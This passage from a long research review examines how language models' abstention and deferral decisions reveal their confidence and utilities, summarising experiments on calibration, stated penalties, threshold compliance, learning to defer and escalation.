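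Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate, but uses them as well as possible. An observer who knows this can still apply the formula, with probabilities based on those two measurements. An observer who doesn't know which information she ignores can still find *c* under a further technical condition, although halving the error may take four times as many decisions instead of twice as many. But if the observer assumes only that her decisions are close to the best possible, even unlimited data won't determine *c*.

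This is compatible with Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because Laidlaw and Russell make the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. They assume that the doctor minimises expected loss and draws the right conclusions from whatever information she uses, and that the observer knows the real probabilities. Model B breaks the assumption about drawing the right conclusions. Laidlaw and Russell's method would give both models an indifference probability of 0.6. Their result is still useful for choosing test questions, because questions that a model is almost certain to get right reveal very little about its threshold.

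### Testing whether confidence drives abstention

The most detailed attempt to separate confidence from the decision to abstain is by Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They tested four older models on 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers each, without telling the models to reason step by step. The experiment had four phases:

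1. The models had to choose an answer. The researchers computed confidence from the probabilities that each model gave to the four options, and separately asked the model to rate its confidence in words.
2. The same questions came with a fifth option, to abstain. The instructions warned that some questions might have no right answer, although all of them did, and added "It's better to be safe than sorry."
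3. The researchers altered one model's internal activations to raise or lower its confidence, and counted how often it abstained.
4. The instructions stated a threshold, from 0 to 100% in steps of 10, and told the model to answer only if its confidence was higher.

In phase 2, GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. It answered 69.1% of the rest correctly, compared with 63.7% when it had to answer everything. Its phase 1 confidence predicted which questions it would skip, with a 10-point rise lowering the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text.

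The results for all four models were:

| Model | Abstained in phase 2 | Confidence at which it abstained half the time in phase 2 | Stated threshold at which it abstained half the time when 80% confident in phase 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 27% | 38% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 82% | 74% | 76% |
| Qwen 80B | 44% | 68% | 67% |

Some of these figures depend heavily on the statistical model. The paper's simplest regression for GPT-4o, which uses confidence alone, implies a phase 2 figure of about 56%, not 77%. The last column leaves out the effect of question difficulty. That effect is small for GPT-4o, but the paper's coefficients imply that including it would raise DeepSeek's figure by about 20 points on an average question.

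Phase 3 provides the causal evidence, using Gemma because the method requires access to a model's internals. The researchers took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 on which the best answer had a large lead over abstaining and 25 on which the lead was small. They subtracted the average activations for the small-lead group from those for the large-lead group. Then, while Gemma worked on 500 other questions, they added this difference to its activations to raise its confidence, or subtracted it to lower its confidence. Gemma abstained on about 28% of questions without any change, 66.5% at the strongest setting that lowered its confidence, and 7% at the strongest setting that raised it.

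Kumaran and colleagues attribute about 67% of this effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining towards the answers, and 26% to a change in the rule connecting confidence to abstention. That split is less convincing than the overall effect, because their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstention option, which is almost the outcome they want to explain. The activations also came from questions where abstaining was possible, so the difference between the two groups could include reluctance to abstain as well as confidence in the answer. The experiment is good evidence that some internal state related to confidence drives abstention, but a change in how much Gemma valued abstaining might have produced much the same results.

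### What the fitted rule means

For phase 4, the researchers fitted a rule to GPT-4o's choices. Leaving out the small effect of difficulty, the stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and abstain was

1.80 × confidence − 97.6

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence this is about 46%. A model following the instructions exactly would switch at 80%. Turning the rule round gives the confidence that GPT-4o needed at each stated threshold:

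| Stated threshold | Confidence at which GPT-4o was as likely to answer as abstain |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 54% |
| 20% | 65% |
| 50% | 82% |
| 80% | 99% |

GPT-4o was therefore more cautious than its instructions required at every threshold. It also switched from abstaining to answering gradually, so it sometimes answered well below these levels and sometimes abstained well above them.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that departures like this reflect how heavily models implicitly weigh errors and needless abstentions. If so, GPT-4o at 80% confidence treated errors as between four and five times as bad as the instructions implied. But it could equally have applied the stated penalty and acted as if its chance of being right were only 46%. Either explanation needs a correction that changes with confidence, because at 60% confidence the same calculation makes errors about 13 times as bad as the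 instructions implied.

The wording of phase 4 suggests another explanation. The fifth option was to ask an "oracle LLM" for advice, not to say "I don't know", so it is closer to deferral than to abstention. The prompt had just described an oracle that knew all the correct answers. If an adviser is always right and there is no penalty for consulting it, asking is at least as good as answering at any level of confidence. Some of GPT-4o's caution may therefore reflect how good the prompt made the oracle sound.

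The 80% has a deeper problem because it is a calibrated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues adjusted the models' probabilities until they matched how often each model was right on a separate set of questions. The adjustment was large. For GPT-4o, a calibrated confidence of 80% corresponds to a raw probability above 99%. Calibration makes the figures easier to interpret, but it also removes the difference between Model A and Model B, since both would have a calibrated confidence of 60% at the point where they switch.

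The team found that calibrated confidence predicted abstention better than the raw probabilities did, and took this as a sign that the calibrated scores were closer to the models' internal confidence. But they may have predicted better only because they are less bunched near 100%, which suits the regression. Phase 2 therefore shows roughly how accurate a model's borderline answers are, which is mostly what a user needs to know, but not whether the model gives those answers because it tolerates errors or because it underestimates how likely they are.

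### Confidence before and after the decision

The researchers predicted abstention in phases 2 and 4 using the model's confidence from phase 1, when it couldn't abstain. Adding an option to abstain changes the probabilities of the other options, because they all have to add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives its best answer 70% when it can't abstain. With a low stated threshold, it might give abstention 10% and scale the rest down, leaving 63% for the answer. With a high threshold, it might give abstention 60%, leaving 28%. The model is still just as confident in its answer, but someone who took the 28% as its confidence would conclude that it abstained because it was unsure.

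Using these later numbers would also distort the indifference probability. A model that picks its most probable option switches between answering and abstaining when the best answer and the abstention option are equally probable, which means neither can be above 50%. The estimate could then never exceed 50%, even for a model that refused to answer unless it was 95% sure.

GPT-4o's results fit this explanation. With confidence measured in phase 1, abstention correlated at −0.69 with confidence and 0.63 with the stated threshold, so both seemed to matter. With confidence measured in phase 4, the correlations were −0.91 and 0.11. The threshold appeared to have almost no effect because the phase 4 confidence already reflected it.

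Measuring confidence first doesn't fully solve the problem if the model reports its own confidence. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence before they knew they would be able to abstain. Each model later saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or replace it with "I don't know".

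He compared how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with how well it separated answers the model later kept from those it withdrew. His score was the chance that a random right (or kept) answer had higher confidence than a random wrong (or withdrawn) one, so 0.5 means no separation. Across eight combinations of model and question set, confidence ratings in words scored a median of 0.13 higher on predicting whether the model kept its answer than on predicting whether the answer was correct. For confidence computed from probabilities, the difference was only 0.02.

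Kumaran then removed the part of the stated ratings that overlapped with the computed confidence. The remainder still predicted whether the model would keep its answer, but barely predicted whether the answer was right. He interprets stated confidence as mainly a sign of readiness to commit to an answer. The remainder could also be random error in the model's self-assessment, which then influences its decision. Either way, the rating is a poor substitute for the probability of being right.

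If Kumaran's interpretation is correct, stated confidence can hide the preference researchers want to measure. A cautious model might have good evidence for an answer but report 50% confidence because its threshold for committing is high. Researchers could then mistake it for an unsure model with an ordinary threshold. Confidence computed from a phase without abstention is a safer measure, but many deployed models don't provide the probabilities needed to calculate it.

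## Whether language models follow stated stakes

Varying the stakes can separate a model's confidence from its values only if the model acts on the stakes in its instructions. Researchers test this by changing the payoffs stated for each question and checking whether the model's cut-off for answering shifts by the amount calculated from those payoffs.

The cut-off is 0.80 under the general formula for the indifference probability when a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 4 and abstaining earns 0. It rises to 0.89 if a wrong answer loses 8 points, and falls to 0.11 if a right answer earns 8 and a wrong one loses 1. The questions stay the same, so only the decisions about which ones to answer should change.

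Researchers usually see how often a model abstains, but not the confidence cut-off it uses. When the penalty rises from 4 to 8, a model should stop answering questions on which its confidence is between 0.80 and 0.89. There may be few such questions, so a small rise in abstention can be correct. Extreme payoffs give a clearer test because they can make the same decision best at every level of confidence.

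### Announced penalties

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions about medicine, general knowledge and graduate-level science. The prompt listed the points for a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, and told the model to score as high as possible. (The paper calls abstaining "refusing".) A later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* gives these abstention rates for three of the models on the science questions:

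| Points for right / wrong | Cut-off | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 / −1 | 1 | 7% | 42% | 6% |
| 1 / −8 | 0.89 | 6% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 / −4 | 0.80 | 4% | 16% | 4% |
| 4 / −1 | 0.20 | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| 8 / −1 | 0.11 | 3% | 6% | 3% |
| 1 / 0 | 0 | 1% | 2% | 2% |

Each question had four options, so even a random guess had a 25% chance of being right. That means the models should never abstain in the bottom three rows, and they rarely did. In the top row, a right answer earns no points and a wrong one loses a point, so answering can never beat abstaining, however confident the model is. GPT-4o and Gemini still answered more than 90% of the questions.

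Stating the stakes barely improved the scores. With an 8-point penalty, GPT-4o averaged −3.34 points per science question without stated payoffs and −3.21 with them, both below the 0 it would have scored by leaving every question blank.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty as high as 100. Their test, RiskEval, covered ten models and three sets of questions, from school mathematics to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions for experts. Abstention stayed nearly flat as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the models were usually wrong, this was disastrous. Here are the results for five of them, averaged over penalties of 10 and above:

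| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the optimal rule | Utility of the model's own decisions | Utility if the rule decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, with reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |

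(Wang and colleagues scaled utility down for larger penalties. Leaving every question blank scores 0.)

At these penalties, the confidence cut-off for answering is between 91% and 99%. GPT-5 nano's reported confidence averaged 51%, so by that measure it should have abstained on most of the questions.

In the last column, the researchers kept an answer only if the model's stated confidence was at or above the cut-off, instead of letting the model decide whether to answer. Utility rose for all ten models, so their stated confidence contained information that they weren't using. But utility stayed below 0 for every model, because they were too often wrong even when they reported very high confidence.

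The third column is easy to misread for the same reason. Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions fitted the rule more often than any other model's, but it lost heavily. A model that reports 99.5% confidence in every answer can fit the rule perfectly while answering every question, even when the penalty is 100.

### Rewards for abstaining

Abstaining earned nothing in both of these experiments, but Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) awarded points for it in *I-CALM*. They gave GPT-5 mini questions from PopQA, many of them about obscure facts, and let it answer or abstain. After each abstention, they made it give its best guess to find out whether it had withheld a right or wrong answer.

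| Points for right / wrong / abstaining | Cut-off | Coverage | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.70 | 69% | 48% | 90% |
| 100 / −1 / 0.4 | 0.014 | 75% | 40% | 94% |
| 1 / −100 / 0.4 | 0.994 | 69% | 47% | 91% |
| 1 / −1 / 40 | none | 43% | 78% | 68% |

(The coverage figures follow from the paper's error rates and the last two columns.)

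Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, although it should have raised the cut-off from 0.70 to 0.994. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a big effect, and Zong and colleagues conclude that models are far more sensitive to this reward than to the other payoffs.

Even so, GPT-5 mini answered about 43% of the questions when abstaining earned 40 points and a right answer earned 1. With those payoffs, the formula gives an indifference probability of 20.5, so no level of confidence justifies answering.

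The researchers also multiplied all three payoffs by the same number, and behaviour barely changed. Expected utility theory predicts this because only the ratios between payoff differences matter, but a model that ignored the numbers would produce the same result. GPT-5 mini did respond to the presence of payoffs. When the researchers removed them from a longer prompt that also asked for confidence and gave some principles of honest communication, coverage rose from 56% to 76%.

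Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang tried a different scoring rule in a 2026 follow-up to *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong answer and *t*, the stated threshold, for abstaining. This rule is equivalent to the error penalty they had proposed earlier, because subtracting *t* from every payoff and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer.

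They tested four leading models on 4,326 short factual questions. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, quotes the results, converted here to points per question on the penalty scale:

| Model | Score at *t* = 0.75 | Score at *t* = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

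All four models abstained more as *t* rose, a better result than most models in RiskEval achieved. But all four scored below 0 at both thresholds, so each would have done better by never answering. A negative score means the answers a model gave were right less often than *t*. The score doesn't show whether the model discounted the stakes or overestimated its accuracy.

The scores also don't show how much the models responded to the change in threshold. A model that got 67.5% right and 24.2% wrong at both thresholds, and left the rest blank, would have the same two scores as Gemini 3 Pro. The only evidence that the models responded comes from their abstention rates.

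### The effect of one line

A rise in abstention could also come from the prompt's wording. Moon tried to separate this effect from that of the threshold, using four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3). The developers had released versions of each model from three stages of its later training, so there were 12 versions to test. These versions are closely related, so they provide less evidence than 12 independent models would.

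Each prompt contained a factual question and the rule from the 2026 follow-up, which tells the model to abstain below the threshold and gives the credit for doing so. In half the prompts Moon added a line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." Another language model then judged whether each reply was right, wrong or an abstention. The table shows how often the models abstained on the same 500 questions, including some larger models that Moon tested for comparison:

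| Model | No rule, no line | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.9 | *t* = 0.5, with line | *t* = 0.9, with line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the 12 versions | 4% | 24% | 19% | 93% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, as released | 12% | 80% | 68% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, as released | 2% | 8% | 3% | 82% | 78% |
| Phi-4 14B | 6% | 17% | 14% | 38% | 41% |
| Qwen3 14B | 7% | 19% | 19% | 63% | 66% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 6% | 40% | 37% | 97% | 98% |

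At a threshold of 0.75, the extra line raised average abstention across the 12 versions from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with the line and by 5.5 points without it, even though a higher threshold called for more caution.

The line both names a way of abstaining and restricts the form of the reply. A separate test suggests that the naming matters more. Asking for a reply of a few words, without mentioning abstention, lowered the abstention rate to 9%, while telling the models to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, without stating a threshold, raised it to 55%. Three other ways of stating the 0.75 threshold produced rates of 10%, 24% and 35%, a wider spread than any change in the threshold produced on average.

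In a more extreme case, Zong and colleagues found that telling Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, to say "I don't know" when uncertain cut its answer rate on the same questions from 96% to 0.2%.

Moon's result holds even where models had plenty of room to abstain more. With the line, a model that already abstains on 93% of questions at a threshold of 0.5 can't abstain much more at 0.9, but abstention didn't rise without the line either, where the rate was much lower. Four other models that Moon tested abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions with the line, and their rates rose by at most 3.4 points.

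The flat rate could still be rational for a model with very little confidence. A model that was less than 50% confident in nearly every answer should abstain on nearly every question at every threshold from 0.5 up. With the line, the released version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of the 500 questions at 0.5. When it had to answer those questions, it got 32% right, so abstaining on most of them was sensible. It is less plausible that all 483 deserved a confidence below 50%, because after Moon recalibrated the 12 versions' own assessments of their answers, an average of 46% of the questions came out above 50%.

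### Decisions that no fixed confidence explains

Abstention rates can hide inconsistent decisions on individual questions. Suppose a model answers a question at a threshold of 0.5, abstains at 0.75 and answers again at 0.9. No single level of confidence fits the last two decisions, because abstaining at 0.75 means that the model's confidence was no higher than 0.75, and answering at 0.9 means that it was above 0.9.

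Moon looked for such reversals across five thresholds, from 0.5 to 0.99. Without the extra line, they occurred on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% for the released version of OLMo 3. This check doesn't require measuring the model's confidence, which proved difficult in earlier experiments. It only assumes that the confidence stays the same when the threshold changes.

Passing the check is weak evidence that a model follows the stated stakes, because a model that always answers or always abstains will never reverse. OLMo 2 reversed on at most 2.5% of questions, but it answered about 95% of all questions whatever the threshold was.

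Some reversals may also come from random variation. When Moon sampled five replies from OLMo 3 to each of 100 questions, all five made the same decision on only 45 questions. A model so close to the borderline might switch decisions because of a trivial change in the prompt. But random switching should roughly cancel out over hundreds of questions, so it doesn't explain why average abstention fell as the threshold rose.

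The number of reversals also depends on what counts as an abstention. The judging model classified many replies as abstentions even though their first sentence didn't declare one. Under a stricter rule that counted only replies with a phrase such as "I don't know" in the first sentence, OLMo 3's three versions still had reversals on 32% to 54% of questions, but no other model version exceeded 2.3%. The evidence of inconsistency is therefore strong for OLMo 3 and weaker for the rest.

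### Supplying the probability

A model might fail to follow the stakes because it can't estimate its own chance of being right. Researchers can remove this difficulty by telling it that chance.

Moon did this with 50 questions. Each prompt included the model's own earlier answer, a stated probability that it was correct (20, 40, 60, 70, 80, 85 or 95%), the rule, and a request to either give the answer or abstain.

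At 60 to 85%, a model following the rule should answer when the threshold is 0.5 and abstain when it is 0.9. At 20, 40 and 95%, it should make the same decision at both thresholds. Moon's score is the drop in the probability of answering from the lower threshold to the higher one at 60 to 85%, minus the same drop at 20, 40 and 95%. The subtraction removes the effect of any general tendency to abstain more when the prompt mentions a higher number. For example, a model with drops of 0.30 and 0.10 would score 0.20.

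A model that follows the rule exactly scores 1, and one that ignores the threshold scores 0. The 12 versions averaged 0.037.

Even a model with the right cut-offs would score below 1 if it switched gradually from abstaining to answering. It might score 0.55 or 0.22, depending on how gradual the switch is. But the models' cut-offs were also wrong. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75 and then 0.9, the released OLMo 3's cut-off (the point at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain) moved from 0.55 to 0.64 and then 0.68. It moved in the right direction but only about a third as far as it should have, while Tulu 3's moved in the wrong direction.

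For some models, the test may not have removed the effect of their own confidence in the answer. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the probability stated in the prompt. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the stated probability, so its low score is better evidence that it doesn't apply the threshold.

The models did better when the test had no question and only described a quiz with a candidate answer. Their average score rose to 0.18, and one version of Tulu 3 reached 0.51.

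Wu and colleagues had found a much larger difference of this kind in larger models. They replaced the exam questions with four identical boxes, one of which contained a prize, and kept the same payoffs. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined to open a box between 93% and 100% of the time when opening one was a bad bet, and at most 8% of the time when it was a good bet.

The later version of *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* looks for an explanation in the models' written reasoning. Of 100 sampled replies about boxes, 95 used expected values, compared with only 4 of 100 sampled replies to exam questions. One reply gave a confidence of 95% but concluded that an 8-point penalty outweighed the possible gain. The expected score from answering was 0.95 − 0.05 × 8 = 0.55, so the model should have answered.

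If models can do the arithmetic but don't do it unprompted, splitting the task should help. Wu and colleagues used one prompt to get an answer, another to get the model's confidence and a third to decide whether to submit the answer. With an 8-point penalty, this raised the average score on the science questions from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt barely helped. Separate prompts also slightly lowered scores when the penalty for errors was small, presumably because the models abstained on questions they should have answered.

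### Why the stakes have so little effect

The larger models probably understood the rule, since they made nearly perfect decisions about boxes under the same payoffs. Misunderstanding is a better explanation for some of Moon's smaller models. OLMo 2 7B scored below 0.05 even when it had no question to answer, so it may not have understood how the threshold relates to the probability.

Wang and colleagues favour habit as the explanation, meaning that models have learned a strong tendency to answer. This fits their results, because telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. But a tendency to answer can't fully explain the behaviour, since one line made Moon's models abstain on nearly everything. It seems more likely that models have learned how to reply to different kinds of prompt, and that a phrase like "I abstain" leads to a cautious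 reply while the number next to it has little influence.

A model could also have strong values of its own and disregard the announced points, which are worth nothing to it outside the prompt. It would then make the same decisions at every threshold, and could still be maximising expected utility. This would explain a flat abstention rate, but not OLMo 3's frequent reversals or the tendency to answer more as the threshold rises. It also wouldn't explain why different wordings of the same threshold produced rates from 10% to 35%, unless the model's values also depend on the wording.

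The stakes might instead change a model's beliefs, which would make the reversals rational. A model could take a threshold of 0.9 as a hint that the questions are easy, become more confident and answer more of them. RiskEval is some evidence against this, because the models' stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose from 0.1 to 100. But stated confidence is a poor guide to what a model acts on, as Kumaran's work on commitment suggested. Wang and colleagues also tested different models from Moon. Giving the model the probability is a more direct check, and OLMo 3 mostly accepted the figure but still adjusted its decisions too little.

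Of these explanations, habit fits the most results. Models probably also have some real sensitivity to the stakes, which appears to grow with model size. On the test with supplied probabilities, OLMo 2 scored 0.01 at 7 billion parameters and 0.25 at 32 billion, and Qwen3 scored 0.15 at 8 billion and 0.46 at 14 billion. GPT-4o also responded to the stated threshold in the experiment by Kumaran and colleagues, though it was more cautious than the instructions required.

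So Moon's near-zero effects may not hold for much larger models. The four leading models in the 2026 follow-up did respond to *t*, and developers have released stronger models since. But Qwen3 14B shows that the ability to use a supplied probability may not carry over to ordinary questions. When it had to judge its own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased its abstention by only 3.4 points.

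The tasks were also narrow. All of these experiments used questions with checkable answers, and most of the questions were short. The prompts stated the stakes in points. The experiments didn't test whether a model is more careful about a drug dose than a film date when the prompt doesn't mention points.

### What an abstention rate measures

OLMo 3 abstained on 12% of questions when given neither the rule nor the extra line, and on 98% when given both, with the rule's threshold set at 0.9. Most of the difference comes from adding the rule and the line, and very little from the threshold. Someone who inferred the model's values from these rates would therefore reach opposite conclusions about how much weight it gives to avoiding errors, depending on which prompt was used.

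An indifference probability describes how a model weighs errors against right answers, so a model that has one should answer more readily when the penalty for errors falls and less readily when it rises. If the model's decisions stay the same, its abstention rate can't show how it weighs the two, because the rate could come from a utility that the announced payoffs don't affect or from a habit that involves no weighing at all.

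A researcher who wants to infer a model's utilities from when it abstains must first vary the stakes and check that the model responds to them. The check should include payoffs so extreme that confidence shouldn't affect the choice, such as 40 points for abstaining. It should also measure the confidence level below which the model abstains, because a higher abstention rate doesn't show that this cut-off moved by the right amount. The result should hold when the prompt is reworded. If changing the stakes affects abstention less than paraphrasing the prompt does, the effect is hard to interpret as a value.

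A good score doesn't replace this check, because a model can score well without adjusting to the threshold. Under the rule with a threshold of 0.75 and no extra line, OLMo 2 32B scored 0.33 points per question, well above the 0 it would have got by always abstaining. But its abstention rate fell from 40% to 37% as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.9. It did well at 0.75 because the answers it gave were accurate enough for that threshold.

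## The value of deferring to someone else

If the chatbot defers the ibuprofen question to a pharmacist, she may also be wrong, so the utility of deferring depends on whether her answer is right.

Let a right answer be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, whoever gives it. If the pharmacist is right with probability *q* and consulting her costs *k* in time and trouble, deferring is worth *q* − *k*. The chatbot should answer only if

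*p* > *q* − *k*

With *q* = 0.9 and *k* = 0.05, the cut-off is 0.85. If the pharmacist is right only 70% of the time, the cut-off drops to 0.65, even though wrong answers are just as bad.

The severity of errors matters much less for deferral than for abstention, because however bad errors are, it makes no sense to pass a question to someone who is less likely to get it right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses λ points and ringing the pharmacist loses half a point. The gap between a right and a wrong answer is 1 + λ, so on the 0-to-1 scale *k* is 0.5/(1 + λ). When λ rises from 4 to 99, *k* falls from 0.1 to 0.005, and the cut-off with the better pharmacist rises from 0.80 to 0.895. For abstention, the same change would raise the cut-off from 0.80 to 0.99.

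The relevant *q* is the pharmacist's accuracy on the question being deferred. A pharmacist who is right 95% of the time overall may be right only 70% of the time on the unusual questions that a chatbot refers to them.

If the chatbot can also abstain, it should compare the values of answering, deferring and abstaining. The woman valued abstaining at 0.8. Deferring to the better pharmacist is worth 0.85 to her, so the chatbot should never abstain while that pharmacist is available. Deferring to the worse pharmacist is worth 0.65, so the chatbot should never do it.

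### Separating beliefs about the recipient from the value of deferring

Suppose a chatbot defers to the pharmacist on every question where its confidence is below 0.85. It may be acting as if she is right 90% of the time (*q* = 0.9) and calling her carries a penalty of 0.05 (*k* = 0.05). Or it may be acting as if she is right 80% of the time, the penalty is the same, and handing over the decision is worth an extra 0.1, whatever she says. If we call this extra value *v*, the cut-off is *q* − *k* + *v*, and we can't work out the three values separately from one measured cut-off.

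An experimenter can separate them by stating *q* and *k* in the prompt and varying each independently. The prompt should also supply the chance that the model's own answer is right, as Moon's did. The experimenter finds the cut-off for each combination and subtracts *q* − *k*. Here are the results for two imaginary models:

| *q* | *k* | *q* − *k* | Model D's cut-off | Remainder | Model E's cut-off | Remainder |
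| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0 |

Model D's remainder is always 0.05, which we can read as the value it places on deferring in itself. Model E's remainder also averages 0.05, but its cut-off moves only half as far as *q* does. Model E may place no value on deferring and instead act as if the recipient's accuracy were halfway between the stated figure and 0.9. So the remainder is good evidence of a value only if it stays the same when *q* and *k* change.

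Even a constant remainder could include other expected benefits, such as an effect on how users treat later advice. A further check is to show the model the recipient's answer and let it either pass that answer on as its own or defer. The user gets the same answer at the same cost either way, so if the model still prefers to defer, its preference depends on who makes the decision.

*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) describes an experiment close to this design. The researchers showed models ten past predictions by a human expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked the models to bet $100 on either the expert or the algorithm. One predictor was 90% accurate and the other 50%, and the researchers switched whether the expert or the algorithm was the more accurate one.

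Researchers tested eight models in 2024, and most favoured the algorithm over the human experts. The researchers' regression implies that the smaller models picked the better predictor about 78% of the time when it was the algorithm, but only 31% when it was the human. For the larger models, the figures were 97% and 68%. Yet when asked how much they trusted each, without being shown a track record, all eight gave the human experts higher ratings on average.

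Some of this could be a prior belief that algorithms predict better, since ten examples are limited evidence. The bet was also between two recipients, so it can show which kind of recipient a model prefers, but not how much the model values deferring. When Bo and colleagues repeated the experiment in January 2026 with six newer models, the smaller ones chose correctly about 93% of the time when the human was better and 98% when the algorithm was. That difference was no longer quite significant, and the average gap in stated trust had almost disappeared.

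The preference may also depend on the task. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) found that models revised their answers more readily towards answers labelled as coming from human experts than from other language models, even when the experts were wrong.

### Learning to defer

In research on learning to defer, the designer sets the loss for deferring rather than eliciting it. Madras and colleagues train a model to minimise a total loss, which depends on the model's own error when it predicts, and on the other decision-maker's error plus an optional fixed penalty when it defers.

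Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that if only errors matter, the best rule is to defer whenever the model's chance of being right, *p*, is no higher than the expert's, *q*. They also allow a penalty, *k*, for consulting the expert. The expected loss is then 1 − *p* from predicting and 1 − *q* + *k* from deferring, so the cut-off is again *q* − *k*.

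The designer doesn't need to know *q* in advance. Mozannar and Sontag use training examples that include both the right answers and the expert's past decisions. They treat "defer" as one more label, which counts as correct whenever the expert was correct. The model learns to classify and to defer at the same time, so it can specialise in cases where the expert is weak.

They illustrate this with two groups of cases, a model too simple to fit both, and an expert who is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone has to fit both groups and may do badly on each, but if it is trained with the expert, it can defer on the larger group and learn the smaller one well. The option to defer therefore changes the model's own accuracy, so the designer can't measure *p* and *q* beforehand as independent quantities.

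A designer can also treat the expert's errors as better or worse than the model's. In *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), deferring costs α if the expert is wrong, plus β in every case. The model should then answer when

*p* > 1 − α(1 − *q*) − β

If α is 1, this is the same as the earlier rule. A hospital that is liable for its software's mistakes but not for those of an outside doctor might set α at 0.5. With *q* = 0.9 and β = 0.05, lowering α from 1 to 0.5 raises the cut-off from 0.85 to 0.90.

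This gives a second explanation of Model E's cut-offs. The model could be using the stated accuracy, weighting the recipient's errors half as heavily as its own, and applying a penalty of 0.05 to deferring. Those values produce exactly the cut-offs in the table. Asking Model E to estimate the recipient's accuracy might help to decide between the two explanations, if its answer matches the estimate it acts on.

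### When language models escalate

Developers rarely give a language model an explicit penalty for escalating a decision, which means passing it to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, measured the cut-offs that eight models use for deciding when to escalate without one. The models predicted human decisions, such as whether a lender would approve a loan or which of two films a user would prefer. Each prompt included a simple statistical rule and its accuracy, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

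The researchers fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which it would escalate half the time:

| Model | Cut-off | Cost of an error, in escalations, that would justify it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
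| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

(The last column follows from the study's formula, in which the best cut-off is 1 minus the cost of escalating divided by the cost of an error.)

The formula has no *q* because the right answer in these tasks is whatever the person decided, so the person is always right. But the models may not have assumed this. GPT-5-mini's 53% could mean that it acts as if escalation carries a large penalty or as if the person is unreliable, and the study didn't vary the person's reliability. The cut-offs are also rough, since some models' escalation rates didn't fall steadily as accuracy rose. The models still differ widely. At 85% accuracy, GPT-5-mini would usually act and GPT-5-nano would usually escalate, although they belong to the same family.

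If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, a model should escalate when its answer is less than 75% likely to be right. Telling Qwen3.5-9B this ratio raised its share of correct decisions only from 62% to 64%. Letting it reason at length without being told the ratio had no effect, but doing both raised the share to 79%. Doing both raised GPT-5-mini's share from 65% to 87%.

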